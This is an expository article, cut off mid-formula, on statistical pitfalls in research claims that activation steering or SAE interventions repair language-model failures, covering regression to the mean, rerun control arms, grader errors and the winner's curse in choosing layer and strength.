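# Statistical pitfalls in claims that activation interventions fix model failures

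## Activation interventions and what a repair claim says

An activation intervention changes a language model's internal activations while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers use these interventions to study how models work and to change their behaviour, for instance to shift a chatbot's tone or to steer a model that has gone wrong on a maths problem towards better reasoning. Some researchers make a repair claim, meaning they report that the intervention turned a certain share of the model's failures into successes. That share can be much larger than the real effect, depending on how the researchers picked the failures, the intervention and its settings.

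A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it using a series of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from these numbers and adds it to the list. The values in the list at a given layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Later layers use the results of earlier ones, so changing the activations at a middle layer can change the prediction.

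### Kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention adds something to the list. In the procedure that *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes, one takes the activations at a chosen layer, adds a small vector or rescales them, and feeds the result back into the model. For addition the formula is

h' = h + c·v

where h is the list of activations, v is a steering vector of the same length and c is the strength. The usual recipe for v needs two sets of examples, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that lacks it:

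v = (mean of h over examples with the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples without it)

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this recipe to 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For honesty, a pair might be the question of whether the sky is often blue, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". They computed each vector from 250 examples, added it at layer 13, and compared the model's answers with and without it on 500 further prompts. On average the vectors moved the model towards the target answer, but for about a third of the samples they moved it away.

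Turner and colleagues introduced activation engineering in 2023. Zou and colleagues worked on much the same idea that year, calling it representation engineering, and Panickssery and colleagues then developed the method of contrasting two sets of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the approach is appealing because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and takes few resources to apply.

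Two sets of examples rarely differ in one respect only, so a steering vector may carry several behaviours at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt at finer control. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few components out of a large stock:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M

Each f is a fixed direction called a feature, each z measures how active that feature is on the current input, and b is a constant. For any given input, nearly all the z's are zero. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on lists of 4,096 activations and let only 50 features be active at a time. A person can often name the concept a feature responds to.

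To raise a feature, a researcher adds c·f, where the steering vector f is the feature's direction. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also multiplies this by the feature's highest activation during training, which keeps the added amount in proportion to the feature's normal range. Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value k for every input, using h' = h + (k − z)·f, so the size of the change depends on z, the feature's activation before the intervention.

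Ablation removes a component. For an SAE feature, this means clamping it at zero. For any other unit direction u, it means subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along u: h' = h − (h·u)u. Subtracting a fixed amount of a feature is cruder because it can overshoot zero. When Fang and colleagues did this to a feature linked to double-checking, the model's checks fell from 13 to 9 per response and its accuracy fell from 46.67% to 43.33%.

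Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations from another. In one experiment in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted identical items in a sequence. The experimenters kept the text the same but replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items with those from a donor sequence that had a different count. The open model gpt-oss-20b then continued from the donor's count in 10 of 13 held-out cases (cases not used to set up the edit), while sham edits had no effect.

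All these methods can test for causes. A feature might be active whenever a model errs and still not cause the error, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing the feature is one of the most direct ways to find out. To claim a repair, researchers must also use the same experiment to estimate how much the change helps.

### Why one question can come out right and then wrong

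Once the model has scored the possible next tokens, the software has to pick one. Usually it draws at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the scores matter. A token with score s gets the probability

p = exp(s/T) / (sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens)

Suppose only two tokens are possible and one scores a point higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at T = 1 and 84% of the time at T = 0.6. As T approaches 0, this percentage approaches 100%. Greedy decoding is that limit, where the software always picks the top-scoring token.

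At any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of code generation, notes that the difference may be a renamed variable or a different algorithm. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, so their runs have many places to diverge. Fang and colleagues put the typical length at about 15,000 tokens for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It is therefore better to think of a model as having a probability of success on each question than as being able or unable to answer it. If that probability is 0.7, three runs in ten will fail on average, and one failed run cannot show whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.

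Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions sampled. Across a very large number of comparisons between pairs of models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise.

Greedy decoding often fails to make runs repeatable in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI lab Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature 0 included 80 different texts. They first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and on a server that order changes with the number of requests handled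 together. Other people's traffic therefore changes the token scores slightly, which can flip a near-tie. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Some commercial models have no working temperature control, including 33 of the 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. One model that accepted temperature 0 answered the same counting questions five times. All five runs agreed on 83% of the questions, compared with the 87% expected from independent random draws.

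Greedy decoding can also make a reasoning model worse. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model got 61.7% of a set of maths problems right under greedy decoding and 73.3% at temperature 0.6, because greedy runs easily fall into loops or hit the length limit. Qwen warns users of Qwen3-8B against greedy decoding in its reasoning mode for a similar reason and recommends a temperature of 0.6. Researchers who want to study such a model as people use it will have to sample, so their results will vary by chance from run to run.

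### A sample repair study

A repair study usually starts by collecting failures. The researchers then look for a direction or feature, choose a layer and a strength, rerun the failed cases with the intervention on, and report the share that now succeed. The study of SAE steering by Fang and colleagues is a useful example because it follows this order and is more careful than many.

The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama-8B (a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason). The problems came from MATH500 (mathematics), the 2025 AIME and GPQA (hard science questions), and each model answered every problem eight times at temperature 0.6. Each wrong answer counted as one case, which gave 1,536 failures for R1-Llama-8B and 855 for Qwen3-8B.

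The researchers wanted features that would induce a particular reasoning strategy, such as backtracking or checking a result by a second method. They first eliminated more than 99% of the candidates with a quick calculation of which features favour words typical of a strategy ("earlier" and "previous" for backtracking). They then steered with each remaining feature on a small validation set of 50 responses to older AIME problems, and ranked the features by how often another language model judged that the strategy had become more frequent. They kept three features for each of five strategies and trained a small network, the router, to choose among the fifteen according to the state of the reasoning.

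The researchers intervened at the last layer. To set the strength, they started at 15 and lowered it by one until the model stopped repeating itself, then averaged the results over the validation samples. For the repair, they added the word "wait" to the end of the failed reasoning, which prompts the model to keep thinking, and steered the continuation instead of restarting the problem.

Three other methods served as comparisons. Budget Forcing adds the same "wait" without steering. Self-Reflection asks the model to reflect on its earlier answer and write a new one. Vector Steering also extends the reasoning, but steers with a vector from contrasting examples instead of an SAE feature. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method corrected.

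| Method | R1-Llama-8B: MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Qwen3-8B: MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflection | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Budget Forcing | 21 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| Vector Steering | 22 | 2 | 9 | 21 | 8 | 8 |
| SAE steering | 33 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 12 |

The best result is 33%, for R1-Llama-8B on MATH500. A quick reader might take this to mean steering repairs a third of the model's errors on that test.

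### Apparent repair rate and net gain

The 33% is an apparent repair rate, the share of previously failed cases that succeed with the intervention on. Showing that the intervention repairs failures requires the net gain, which is the average outcome with the intervention minus the average outcome without it, on the same kind of case. Both outcomes must be measured in runs that were not used to select the cases.

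For one failed case, let Y₁ be the result of a new run with the intervention and Y₀ the result of a new run without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Averaging over the failed cases,

apparent repair rate = average of Y₁

net gain = average of Y₁ − average of Y₀

and so

apparent repair rate − net gain = average of Y₀.

The apparent repair rate exceeds the net gain by the average of Y₀, which is exactly the share of failures that would have come right with no intervention. The two rates are equal only if every failure would recur without the intervention.

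When researchers select only cases the model failed, the initial success rate is zero because of that selection, so it doesn't show how many cases would succeed if the model were run again without the intervention. Suppose 33 of 100 such cases succeed with the intervention. If none would have succeeded without it, the net gain is 33 points. If 21 would have, the gain is 12 points. If 40 would have, the intervention did harm, though the researchers could still report that it fixed a third of the errors.

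Budget Forcing reaches 21% where steering reaches 33%. Budget Forcing continues the same failed reasoning from the same "wait", so it is a fair estimate of what happens without steering, and the gain from steering is 12 percentage points. In their abstract, Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 7 percentage points over both models and all three tests. Their design lacks a rerun arm, in which the model restarts the failed problem with fresh sampling and no intervention. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether steering a failed attempt works better than discarding it and asking again.

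Sometimes nearly all the untreated failures fail again. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), which studied interventions on AI agents that do not touch activations, included a plain rerun. Among 267 failures it attributed to a lack of capability, the rerun fixed one (0.37%) and changing the model fixed 65.54%, so subtracting the rerun rate barely changes the result. *FormInv* (2026) asked models about reworded mathematical theorems and drew eight samples per item to separate steady failures from chance ones. For Claude Haiku, rewording overturned a correct answer on 37.5% of theorems, and on 35.4% of theorems the model then failed in at least three-quarters of its samples. Both studies could show that chance played a small part because they had run the untreated model more than once.

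Another design avoids the problem by not selecting failures for the final test. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. Its intervention acts only when a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, disagrees with the model's answer. The researchers chose the layer using failures from a validation set, then applied the method to every test trial, including those the model already had right. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models. This is a net gain over all cases, which is a broader measure than a net gain over failures and not interchangeable with it.

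Language models make it unusually easy to compare outcomes with and without an intervention, because a model can take the same question again with no memory of the first try. By contrast, as Wang observes, a patient cannot undo a treatment and a person cannot forget an earlier attempt.

Three choices can push the reported rate above the net gain. Researchers may select failures by a single low score, which includes cases the model often gets right. They may tune the strength or the layer on the same cases whose repair they report, or pick features after seeing which ones work. Fang and colleagues set their strengths and ranked their features on problems outside the test sets, but they counted a case as a failure after a single wrong answer.

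## Collecting failures without counting chance recovery as repair

Fang and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a failure, so their collection probably included problems that the model usually gets right. The model would have solved most of those on the next attempt without any steering. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to their own average when measured again.

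### From heights to blood pressure

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, and averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. The children of tall couples were also taller than average, but only by about two-thirds as much as their parents. A couple three inches above average would have children about two inches above it.

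Regression to the mean is a statistical effect, not a genetic one (Senn 2011, *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*). An extreme value is usually extreme partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to the second measurement. Galton attributed the effect to ancestry, reasoning that a child inherits partly from remote forebears, who are average on the whole, and that this dilutes what the parents pass on. But in his own figures, the parents of an unusually tall man were, on average, only a third as far from the mean as he was, which dilution by ancestors cannot explain.

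Senn illustrates this with simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people on two dates, with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 mmHg both times. A typical trial would call back only the people with high first readings, here the 285 above 95 mmHg. Their average fell by more than 2 mmHg. Other people's readings rose from normal to high, but they were among the 715 whom such a trial would not measure again.

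When the two measurements have the same mean and spread, and one predicts the other along a straight line, the size of the effect is

expected shift = (1 − reliability) × distance from the mean

The distance is how far the selected group's first average is from the average of everyone. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between cases rather than from chance. It equals the correlation between the two measurements, which was just under 0.8 in Senn's simulation. If the readings follow a bell curve, the 285 people start about 10 mmHg above the mean, and the formula predicts a fall of (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2 mmHg.

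*Regression to the mean* (Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, 2005) explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group selected by its first score. Both conditions hold in a repair study that collects failures from one run. The paper recommends addressing the problem in both study design and analysis.

Clinical trials use a control group to account for regression to the mean. Treated and untreated patients both drift back towards the average, so the difference between the groups at the end is a fair estimate of the treatment's effect, while the change within the treated group is not. Senn adds that improvement in a placebo group may also be regression to the mean. To detect a true placebo effect, a trial needs a third group that receives nothing, and few trials have one. Several studies of code repair have used such a group.

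### A thousand questions

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model has a 0.95 probability of answering each of 700 questions correctly, a 0.5 probability for each of another 200, and a 0.05 probability for each of the remaining 100. The researchers run the test once, collect the wrong answers, and then rerun all the questions, changing only the random sampling. The table gives the expected counts.

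| Questions | Chance of success | Wrong in run 1 | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 0.77 on average | 230 | 88 | 88 |

Rerunning the model without the intervention "repairs" 88 of the 230 failures, or 38%. A steering vector with no effect would have the same apparent repair rate in this study, and a mildly harmful one might still reach 30%. Only 95 of the 230 failures come from questions the model almost never answers correctly, though readers are likely to picture these when told that an intervention repairs the model's errors.

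The last two columns match in every row because a question with success probability p has the same chance of going from wrong to right, (1 − p)p, as from right to wrong, p(1 − p). Overall accuracy therefore stays at 77%, with the 88 recoveries offset by 88 correct answers that become wrong. A study that keeps only the initial failures misses those 88 new errors, just as Senn's imaginary trial misses the people whose blood pressure rose.

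In general,

share of failures that recover = average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

This is the classical formula in another form. Write μ for the average of p, and let the reliability of a single run be r = (variance of p) / (μ(1 − μ)). A little algebra turns the expression above into

share of failures that recover = (1 − r) × μ

Every failed question scored 0, which is μ below the mean. In the example, μ is 0.77 and the variance of p is 0.089, so the reliability r is 0.50 and the expected chance recovery is (1 − 0.50) × 0.77, or 38%. If the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, r would be 1 and no failures would recover by chance. If every question had the same p, r would be 0 and the failed questions would succeed on the rerun as often as any others.

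One response is to require more failures before counting a question. If a question must fail all k of k runs, the expected rate of chance recovery on the next run is the average of p(1 − p)^k divided by the average of (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that the model answers a given question correctly on a single run and both averages are taken over all questions.

| Failures required | Questions collected | Succeed on the next unchanged run |
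|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 230 | 38% |
| 2 of 2 | 142 | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 111 | 15% |
| 8 of 8 | 67 | 6% |

Using three runs removes most of the false repairs and nearly all the questions that the model usually gets right. The false-repair rate cannot fall below 5%, because the model answers even the hardest questions correctly 5% of the time.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, applied a filter about as strict as the one in the last row to three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The filter left 290 pairings of a model with a programming exercise in which all eight earlier programs had failed the public tests. İşcan then gave each pairing four attempts from the original prompt, without mentioning the earlier failures. The models solved 26 of the 290 (9%), even though solutions now also had to pass hidden tests. One of the study's repair methods also solved 26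 in four attempts, matching chance.

Strict selection also changes what the study measures. Suppose a steering vector raises the probability of a correct answer on the coin-flip questions from 0.5 to 0.9 and does not affect the others. Among questions that failed once, the apparent repair rate is 56% and the net gain is 17 percentage points, while among questions that failed three times, the apparent rate is 24% and the net gain is 9 points. Both net gains are correct, but they describe different sets of questions, and the stricter set leaves out most of the cases that this vector helps. Researchers who want to know whether an intervention makes a model more consistent should keep the questions it answers inconsistently and measure their chance recovery directly.

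### Greedy decoding

The chance recoveries described so far come from sampling. Greedy decoding removes them when it is truly repeatable, because an unchanged rerun then gives the same wrong answer every time. The apparent repair rate therefore equals the net gain. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports such repeatability during preparation for a study of code repair, where greedy retries returned byte-identical programs.

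Such a rerun still cannot show that the content of the intervention mattered. Every case in the set starts out wrong, so a disturbance can only raise the set's score or leave it unchanged. Any answers that the same disturbance turns from right to wrong are outside the set, so the score doesn't count them.

Suppose a model using greedy decoding answers 770 of 1,000 questions correctly. Adding a small meaningless vector to its activations could tip enough near-ties between tokens to turn 23 wrong answers right and 23 right answers wrong, leaving accuracy at 77%. A study of only the 230 failures would report that the vector repairs 10% of them, while an unchanged rerun repairs none. The vector did correct those answers, but almost any other small vector might have corrected as many. The study would report the same 10% if the vector had broken 60 correct answers instead of 23.

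Small disturbances change a fair number of results in practice. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from users of Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputers and traces bad answers to causes such as missing documentation or a poor prompt. The team edited a prompt without changing its meaning, which forced the software to generate new responses instead of reusing stored ones. In two trials, the edit changed 9 and 11 of 171 diagnoses. Only two diagnoses changed both times, so the team could not have removed the instability by deleting a fixed list of cases.

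In one run of the team's repair experiments, 27 of 188 results changed but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points, so about 15 results changed in one direction and 12 in the other. A set made up only of failures would have included only the changes from failure to success.

The same project shows why researchers should check that greedy decoding is on. One part of the system set the temperature to 0, but the server it used did not apply the setting. Two otherwise identical runs produced different search queries for all 78 questions tested, and these differences changed 16% of the final diagnoses.

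A study that uses greedy decoding therefore needs a control other than an unchanged rerun. Also running the intervention on prompts the model originally answered correctly shows which answers it breaks. A random-direction control shows how many failures a meaningless change of similar size would fix. Researchers can also sample outputs instead of decoding greedily, both with and without the intervention.

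### When the grader makes the mistake

Some of the collected failures may be correct answers that the grader rejected. This matters most for strong models, which produce few real failures. Suppose a model always answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other 50 incorrectly, and the grader rejects 3% of correct answers at random. The grader adds about 28 false failures to the 50 real ones. If the researchers grade the same answers a second time, about 35% of the "failures" pass, though the model has not run again.

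*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) describes two faults in the software used for a code-repair study. The test program at first stopped any solution after five seconds. One correct solution needed about 5.1 seconds, so it passed or failed depending on how busy the machine was. The length limit also cut off some answers, and the software extracted the wrong text from them and counted the result as a model failure. This affected 78 of 160 answers from one model and 70 of 160 from another. Jha corrected both faults before the main analysis. A study that left them in place could have counted many programs as repaired after only raising the time or length limit.

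A rerun arm controls for random grading errors, because the wrongly rejected answers pass on the second try in both arms, but it doesn't control for consistent ones. If a grader always rejects correct numbers written as fractions, the rerun will fail again, and a steering vector that happens to make the model write decimals will seem to have repaired its arithmetic. To catch this, researchers have to read a sample of the failures before the test and a sample of the repairs afterwards.

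### A rerun arm and separate runs

The direct remedy is to add a rerun arm and subtract its success rate from the intervention's. Jiang and colleagues call the rerun arm the null arm, and they warn against using the original run in its place.

Their main repair was a new prompt meant to stop the assistant from asking users needless clarifying questions. They tested it on 288 questions with two models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant asked for clarification 145 times in the original run and 101 times under the new prompt, an apparent improvement of 44. But it asked only 128 times in the unchanged rerun, so the new prompt accounts for 27 of the 44. With GPT-5.6, the counts were 69 in the original run, 68 in the rerun and 37 under the new prompt, so chance explains almost none of the improvement. Without the rerun, the team could not have seen this difference between the models.

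The modified and unmodified models should get the same number of tries at each failure. In the 1,000-question example, the unmodified model answers 38% of the failed questions correctly on one rerun, but 59% correctly at least once in three reruns. If researchers try three strengths of a steering vector on each failure and count it as repaired when any of them works, they should give the unmodified model three tries as well.

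Liao and Liang built both the subtraction and the separation of runs into a study of AI agents. In Liao and Liang (2026), *Repairs for Whom?*, a repair means going back to an earlier step of a failed episode, replacing one action with another, and letting the agent carry on from there. They define the net gain as

R = p(h, a′) − p(h, a)

where h is the history up to that step, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and p is the probability that the agent then succeeds.

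The second term, the success rate without the repair, varied widely. Without any repair, the agent succeeded in 12% of reruns from the chosen steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and in half of them in τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. In τ²-bench, even the best replacement, chosen in hindsight, added only 28 percentage points. Judging that repair only by the resulting success rate, close to 80%, would overstate its effect nearly threefold.

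For the main tests, Liao and Liang ran each option ten times. They used five runs to choose a repair and the other five to measure its effect, then averaged the results over 50 random splits. This prevents the same lucky run from being used both to choose a repair and to show that it works. On τ²-bench, half of the repairs that looked worthwhile in one set of runs did not hold up in the other, although both sets came from the same agent.

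The rerun needs to use the same model that failed. When Liao and Liang used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose repairs for a 7-billion-parameter one in ALFWorld, the choices did 25 percentage points worse than those based on the smaller model's own runs. Choosing by greedy replay also lowered performance there by 8 to 13 points, because the agent normally samples. The rerun arm should therefore match the intervention arm in everything but the intervention, including the weights, the prompt, the temperature, and the rules for handling malformed output.

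Researchers sometimes already have the data for a rerun arm. Fang and colleagues drew eight answers to every problem. If c of the n answers to a problem are right, then for each wrong answer, c/(n − 1) of the other answers are right. A problem with five right answers out of eight therefore has three failures, each with an estimated rerun success rate of 5/7. Averaging this rate over all the failures estimates how often a fresh start would have solved them, without generating more answers.

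Several baseline runs also give a steadier picture of which questions are hard. If one run has reliability r, the average of n runs has reliability

r_n = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

In the 1,000-question example, this rises from 0.50 for one run to 0.75 for three and 0.89 for eight. Researchers can pick questions by their average score over several runs and expect less regression to the mean. They still need new runs to measure the baseline, because scores from the runs used to select a question are biased downwards, however many runs there are.

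### What reruns revealed about agent and code repair

Much of the recent evidence on chance recovery comes from work on agents and code. The repairs in that work change prompts, program text or an agent's actions, not a model's activations, so their effect sizes are a poor guide to those of steering. But the selection problem is the same, because it depends only on how the untreated model behaves on a second attempt.

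Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied systems in which several language-model agents work together on web tasks. They ran 200 tasks through three such systems and kept 536 failures. Three of the repair methods restarted the whole task, with up to three attempts each. A plain restart solved 6.90% of the failures, asking the system to reflect on its earlier answer solved 4.29%, and adding a critic's advice solved 3.73%. Reflection and criticism each appear to repair a small share of failures, but neither showed a benefit over a plain restart.

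The team's own method did much better. It looks for a suspicious step, replays the recorded run up to that point, and resumes with an instruction suited to the symptom. A single intervention solved 108 of the failures (20.15%), while three plain restarts solved 37. The same replay from a randomly chosen step, with no evidence about the symptom, solved 3.73%. The repair is therefore clearly better than another try, although the experiment cannot separate the benefit of finding the right step from that of the instruction. The method also has a judge inspect every step, and the count of attempts doesn't include that work.

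Outcomes were unstable even though all these runs used temperature 0. A plain restart reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. Most of the other restarts failed in a different way, partly because the agents used live services whose responses sometimes varied. The team also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 restarts failed. Because failures were about ten times as common as successes, the 52% loss among successes and the 7% recovery among failures were closer in absolute numbers. Each round of restarts lost about 28 successes, while up to three rounds recovered 37 failures.

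One recovery shows that a guess can earn a passing grade. The task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, and the system never found the weather records. Under the reflection and critic methods, it replied that it could not determine the rate, and these more careful replies counted as failed repairs. After a plain restart, it answered 30%, admitting that it was relying on general patterns, and the grader accepted this.

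Including a rerun condition reversed the conclusion of Verma's study. A code model with 1.5 billion parameters first used greedy decoding to write one program for each of 378 exercises, and solved 214. For the 164 failures, Verma compared different ways of using up to eight further attempts at temperature 0.8. In the self-repair condition, the model saw its failed program and the test output. In the rerun condition, called blind resampling, it saw only the original prompt.

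Self-repair solved 46 of the 164 failures, an apparent repair rate of 28%, and raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Blind resampling solved 69, or 42%. With the same number of attempts, showing the model its mistake gave accuracy 6.1 points lower than blind resampling and used twice as many output tokens. A placebo condition that showed the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong reached the same accuracy as real test output. Seeing the old program seems to have caused the drop. Models that saw it returned a near-identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

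The loss was similar in a 3-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion parameters it was smaller and not statistically significant. Across six model configurations, the penalty for showing the failed program shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose. Verma's result shows that a method can gain 12 points over doing nothing and still do worse than simply asking again, but it does not make a general case against self-repair in larger models.

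Jha tested a more targeted repair on three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. The method, fault localisation, uses tests to find the lines most likely to contain a bug. A line is more suspect if failing tests run it often and passing tests seldom do. The study began with 488 failed programs and found a suspicious passage in 177 of them, using a stronger set of tests than a programmer would normally have. Each program then received 16 attempts in each of three arms. The model rewrote the suspicious passage in the first arm, rewrote a random passage of the same length in the second, and started again from the original problem in the third.

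Fresh starts succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for localised edits and 1.1% for random edits. A comparison with random edits alone would make localisation look promising, though its advantage over them was not statistically clear in any single model. Of the programs fixed by either a fresh start or a localised edit but not both, 40 were fixed by a fresh start and three by a localised edit. In 49% of localised attempts, the model reproduced the faulty passage word for word. Jha separately tested a fourth model, from another company, which did even worse with localised edits: 0.6% succeeded, compared with 11.9% of fresh starts.

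Equal budgets can mean equal attempts or equal compute, and the choice matters in Jha's study. A localised edit took about 22 tokens on average and a fresh program about 371. When the token budget was too small for one fresh program, edits did better, since 16 of them solved 6.8% of the cases. With any larger budget, fresh programs did better. Steering studies face the same choice when they continue a failed chain of reasoning, as Fang and colleagues did, because a restart means generating all of the reasoning again. If the two arms differ in length, researchers can report the net gain both at equal attempts and at equal tokens.

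## Choosing the layer and strength without inflating the result

A rerun arm corrects for failures that recover by chance, but the choice of layer and strength can still inflate the measured repair rate. Researchers often try several settings on the same failures and report the one that repaired the most. Each measured rate is partly due to chance, and chance has usually raised the highest rate more than the others. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

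### The best of 25 settings that do nothing

Suppose the steering vector in the 1,000-question example is inert, so that 38% of the 230 failures succeed on a new run whatever the layer and strength. The researchers take 50 of these failures and steer them at five layers and five strengths, which makes 25 settings. The standard error, the typical distance between a setting's measured rate and its long-run rate on those 50 questions, is

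standard error = √(average of p(1 − p) / 50) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

where p is the chance of success on one question and the average over the failures is 0.136. The best of K equally good settings will then show, on average, about

expected best rate ≈ true rate + standard error × m_K

Here m_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 25 draws it is 1.97, so the best setting scores about 38 + 10 = 48%.

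| Settings tried | m_K | Best rate, 50 failures | Best rate, all 230 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 44% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 46% | 42% |
| 25 | 1.97 | 48% | 43% |
| 110 | 2.54 | 51% | 44% |

Subtracting the 38% from a rerun arm leaves a net gain of 10 points for a vector that does nothing. The last row represents a realistic search, since a full sweep over layers and strengths in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) took 110 steered runs. The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it is largest for small sets of failures.

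Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give an argument that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If K settings are equally good, and their estimates are independent and each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (1/2)^K. With five settings, that is about 97%.

The winner's curse is weaker when one setting is much better than the others, because luck is then less likely to decide which one wins. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments with two treatments and compared ways of correcting the winner's estimate. Leaving it uncorrected worked best when the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations. For a success rate near 40%, that is about 39 percentage points, and few neighbouring strengths differ by that much. When the treatments were similar,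 cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one half of the data and measures its effect on the other, gave the least biased estimates.

### Correlated settings

The formula assumes that errors are independent across settings. If the errors of every pair of settings have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the bias from 10 points to 7, and 0.9 would cut it to 3.

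One source of correlation is the choice of questions. If the 50 failures happen to include many easy ones, every setting looks better, but no setting gains an advantage over the others. The standard error of 5.2 points therefore excludes this variation. Including it would raise the standard error to 6.9 points.

Trying several settings inflates the best score less when the settings behave alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which lets researchers reuse a test set more often before its scores become misleading. Two nearby strengths may likewise give the same answer to most questions under greedy decoding. Sampling removes much of this protection, because sampling noise is nearly independent even between two runs at the same strength.

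### Counting a case as repaired if any strength works

Some studies count a failure as repaired if any of several strengths works. If the intervention has no effect, the apparent repair rate after m tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^m over the failures. In the example with 230 failures, that rate is 67% after five tries and 89% after 25.

The 67% would stay at 67% even with a million failures, whereas the bias from picking one best setting fades as the set of failures grows. No one could use the intervention this way in practice either, because picking the strength that worked requires knowing the right answer.

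Matching the number of tries in the rerun arm only partly solves the problem. Suppose that one strength raises the chance of success on a question from 0.5 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1. Their average effect is zero, but at least one of them succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two plain reruns. Any spread between settings raises the count of cases where at least one setting succeeds, even when their average effect is zero. The net gain should therefore be measured at a single setting, chosen on other data and applied to every case.

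*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study that shows how repeated attempts accumulate. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, writing on top of a picture misled the model. In the other, swapping a man for a woman moved its guess towards a lower-status job. Participants could see the correct label, turn any SAE component down to zero or up to twice its activation, look at the new prediction, and try again.

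All eight participants corrected both errors, a fix rate of 100%, but the 16 fixes took 29 attempts and only eight came on the first. One participant fixed the first task on the fourth try without working out what was wrong or which component was responsible. Another boosted components related to bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin", which works only for someone who already knows the answer.

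Labarta and colleagues wanted to learn how people reason with steering, and repeated attempts suit that purpose. They call the 100% success rate a ceiling effect because both errors had known causes and obvious visual cues. They warn against expecting similar success on subtler failures. Three participants also pointed out that correcting single predictions does not show that a fix generalises.

### Building the direction from the test cases

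A study that tries only one layer and one strength can still inflate its result if it builds the steering vector from the same cases it later repairs. The vector is a difference between average activations, so it partly encodes the peculiarities of the failures used to compute it.

The effect can be large because activations are long lists of numbers. Suppose that the activations of n successes and n failures are pure noise, spread evenly over d independent directions. Along the difference of their averages, the two groups will still sit about

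√(2d / n) standard deviations

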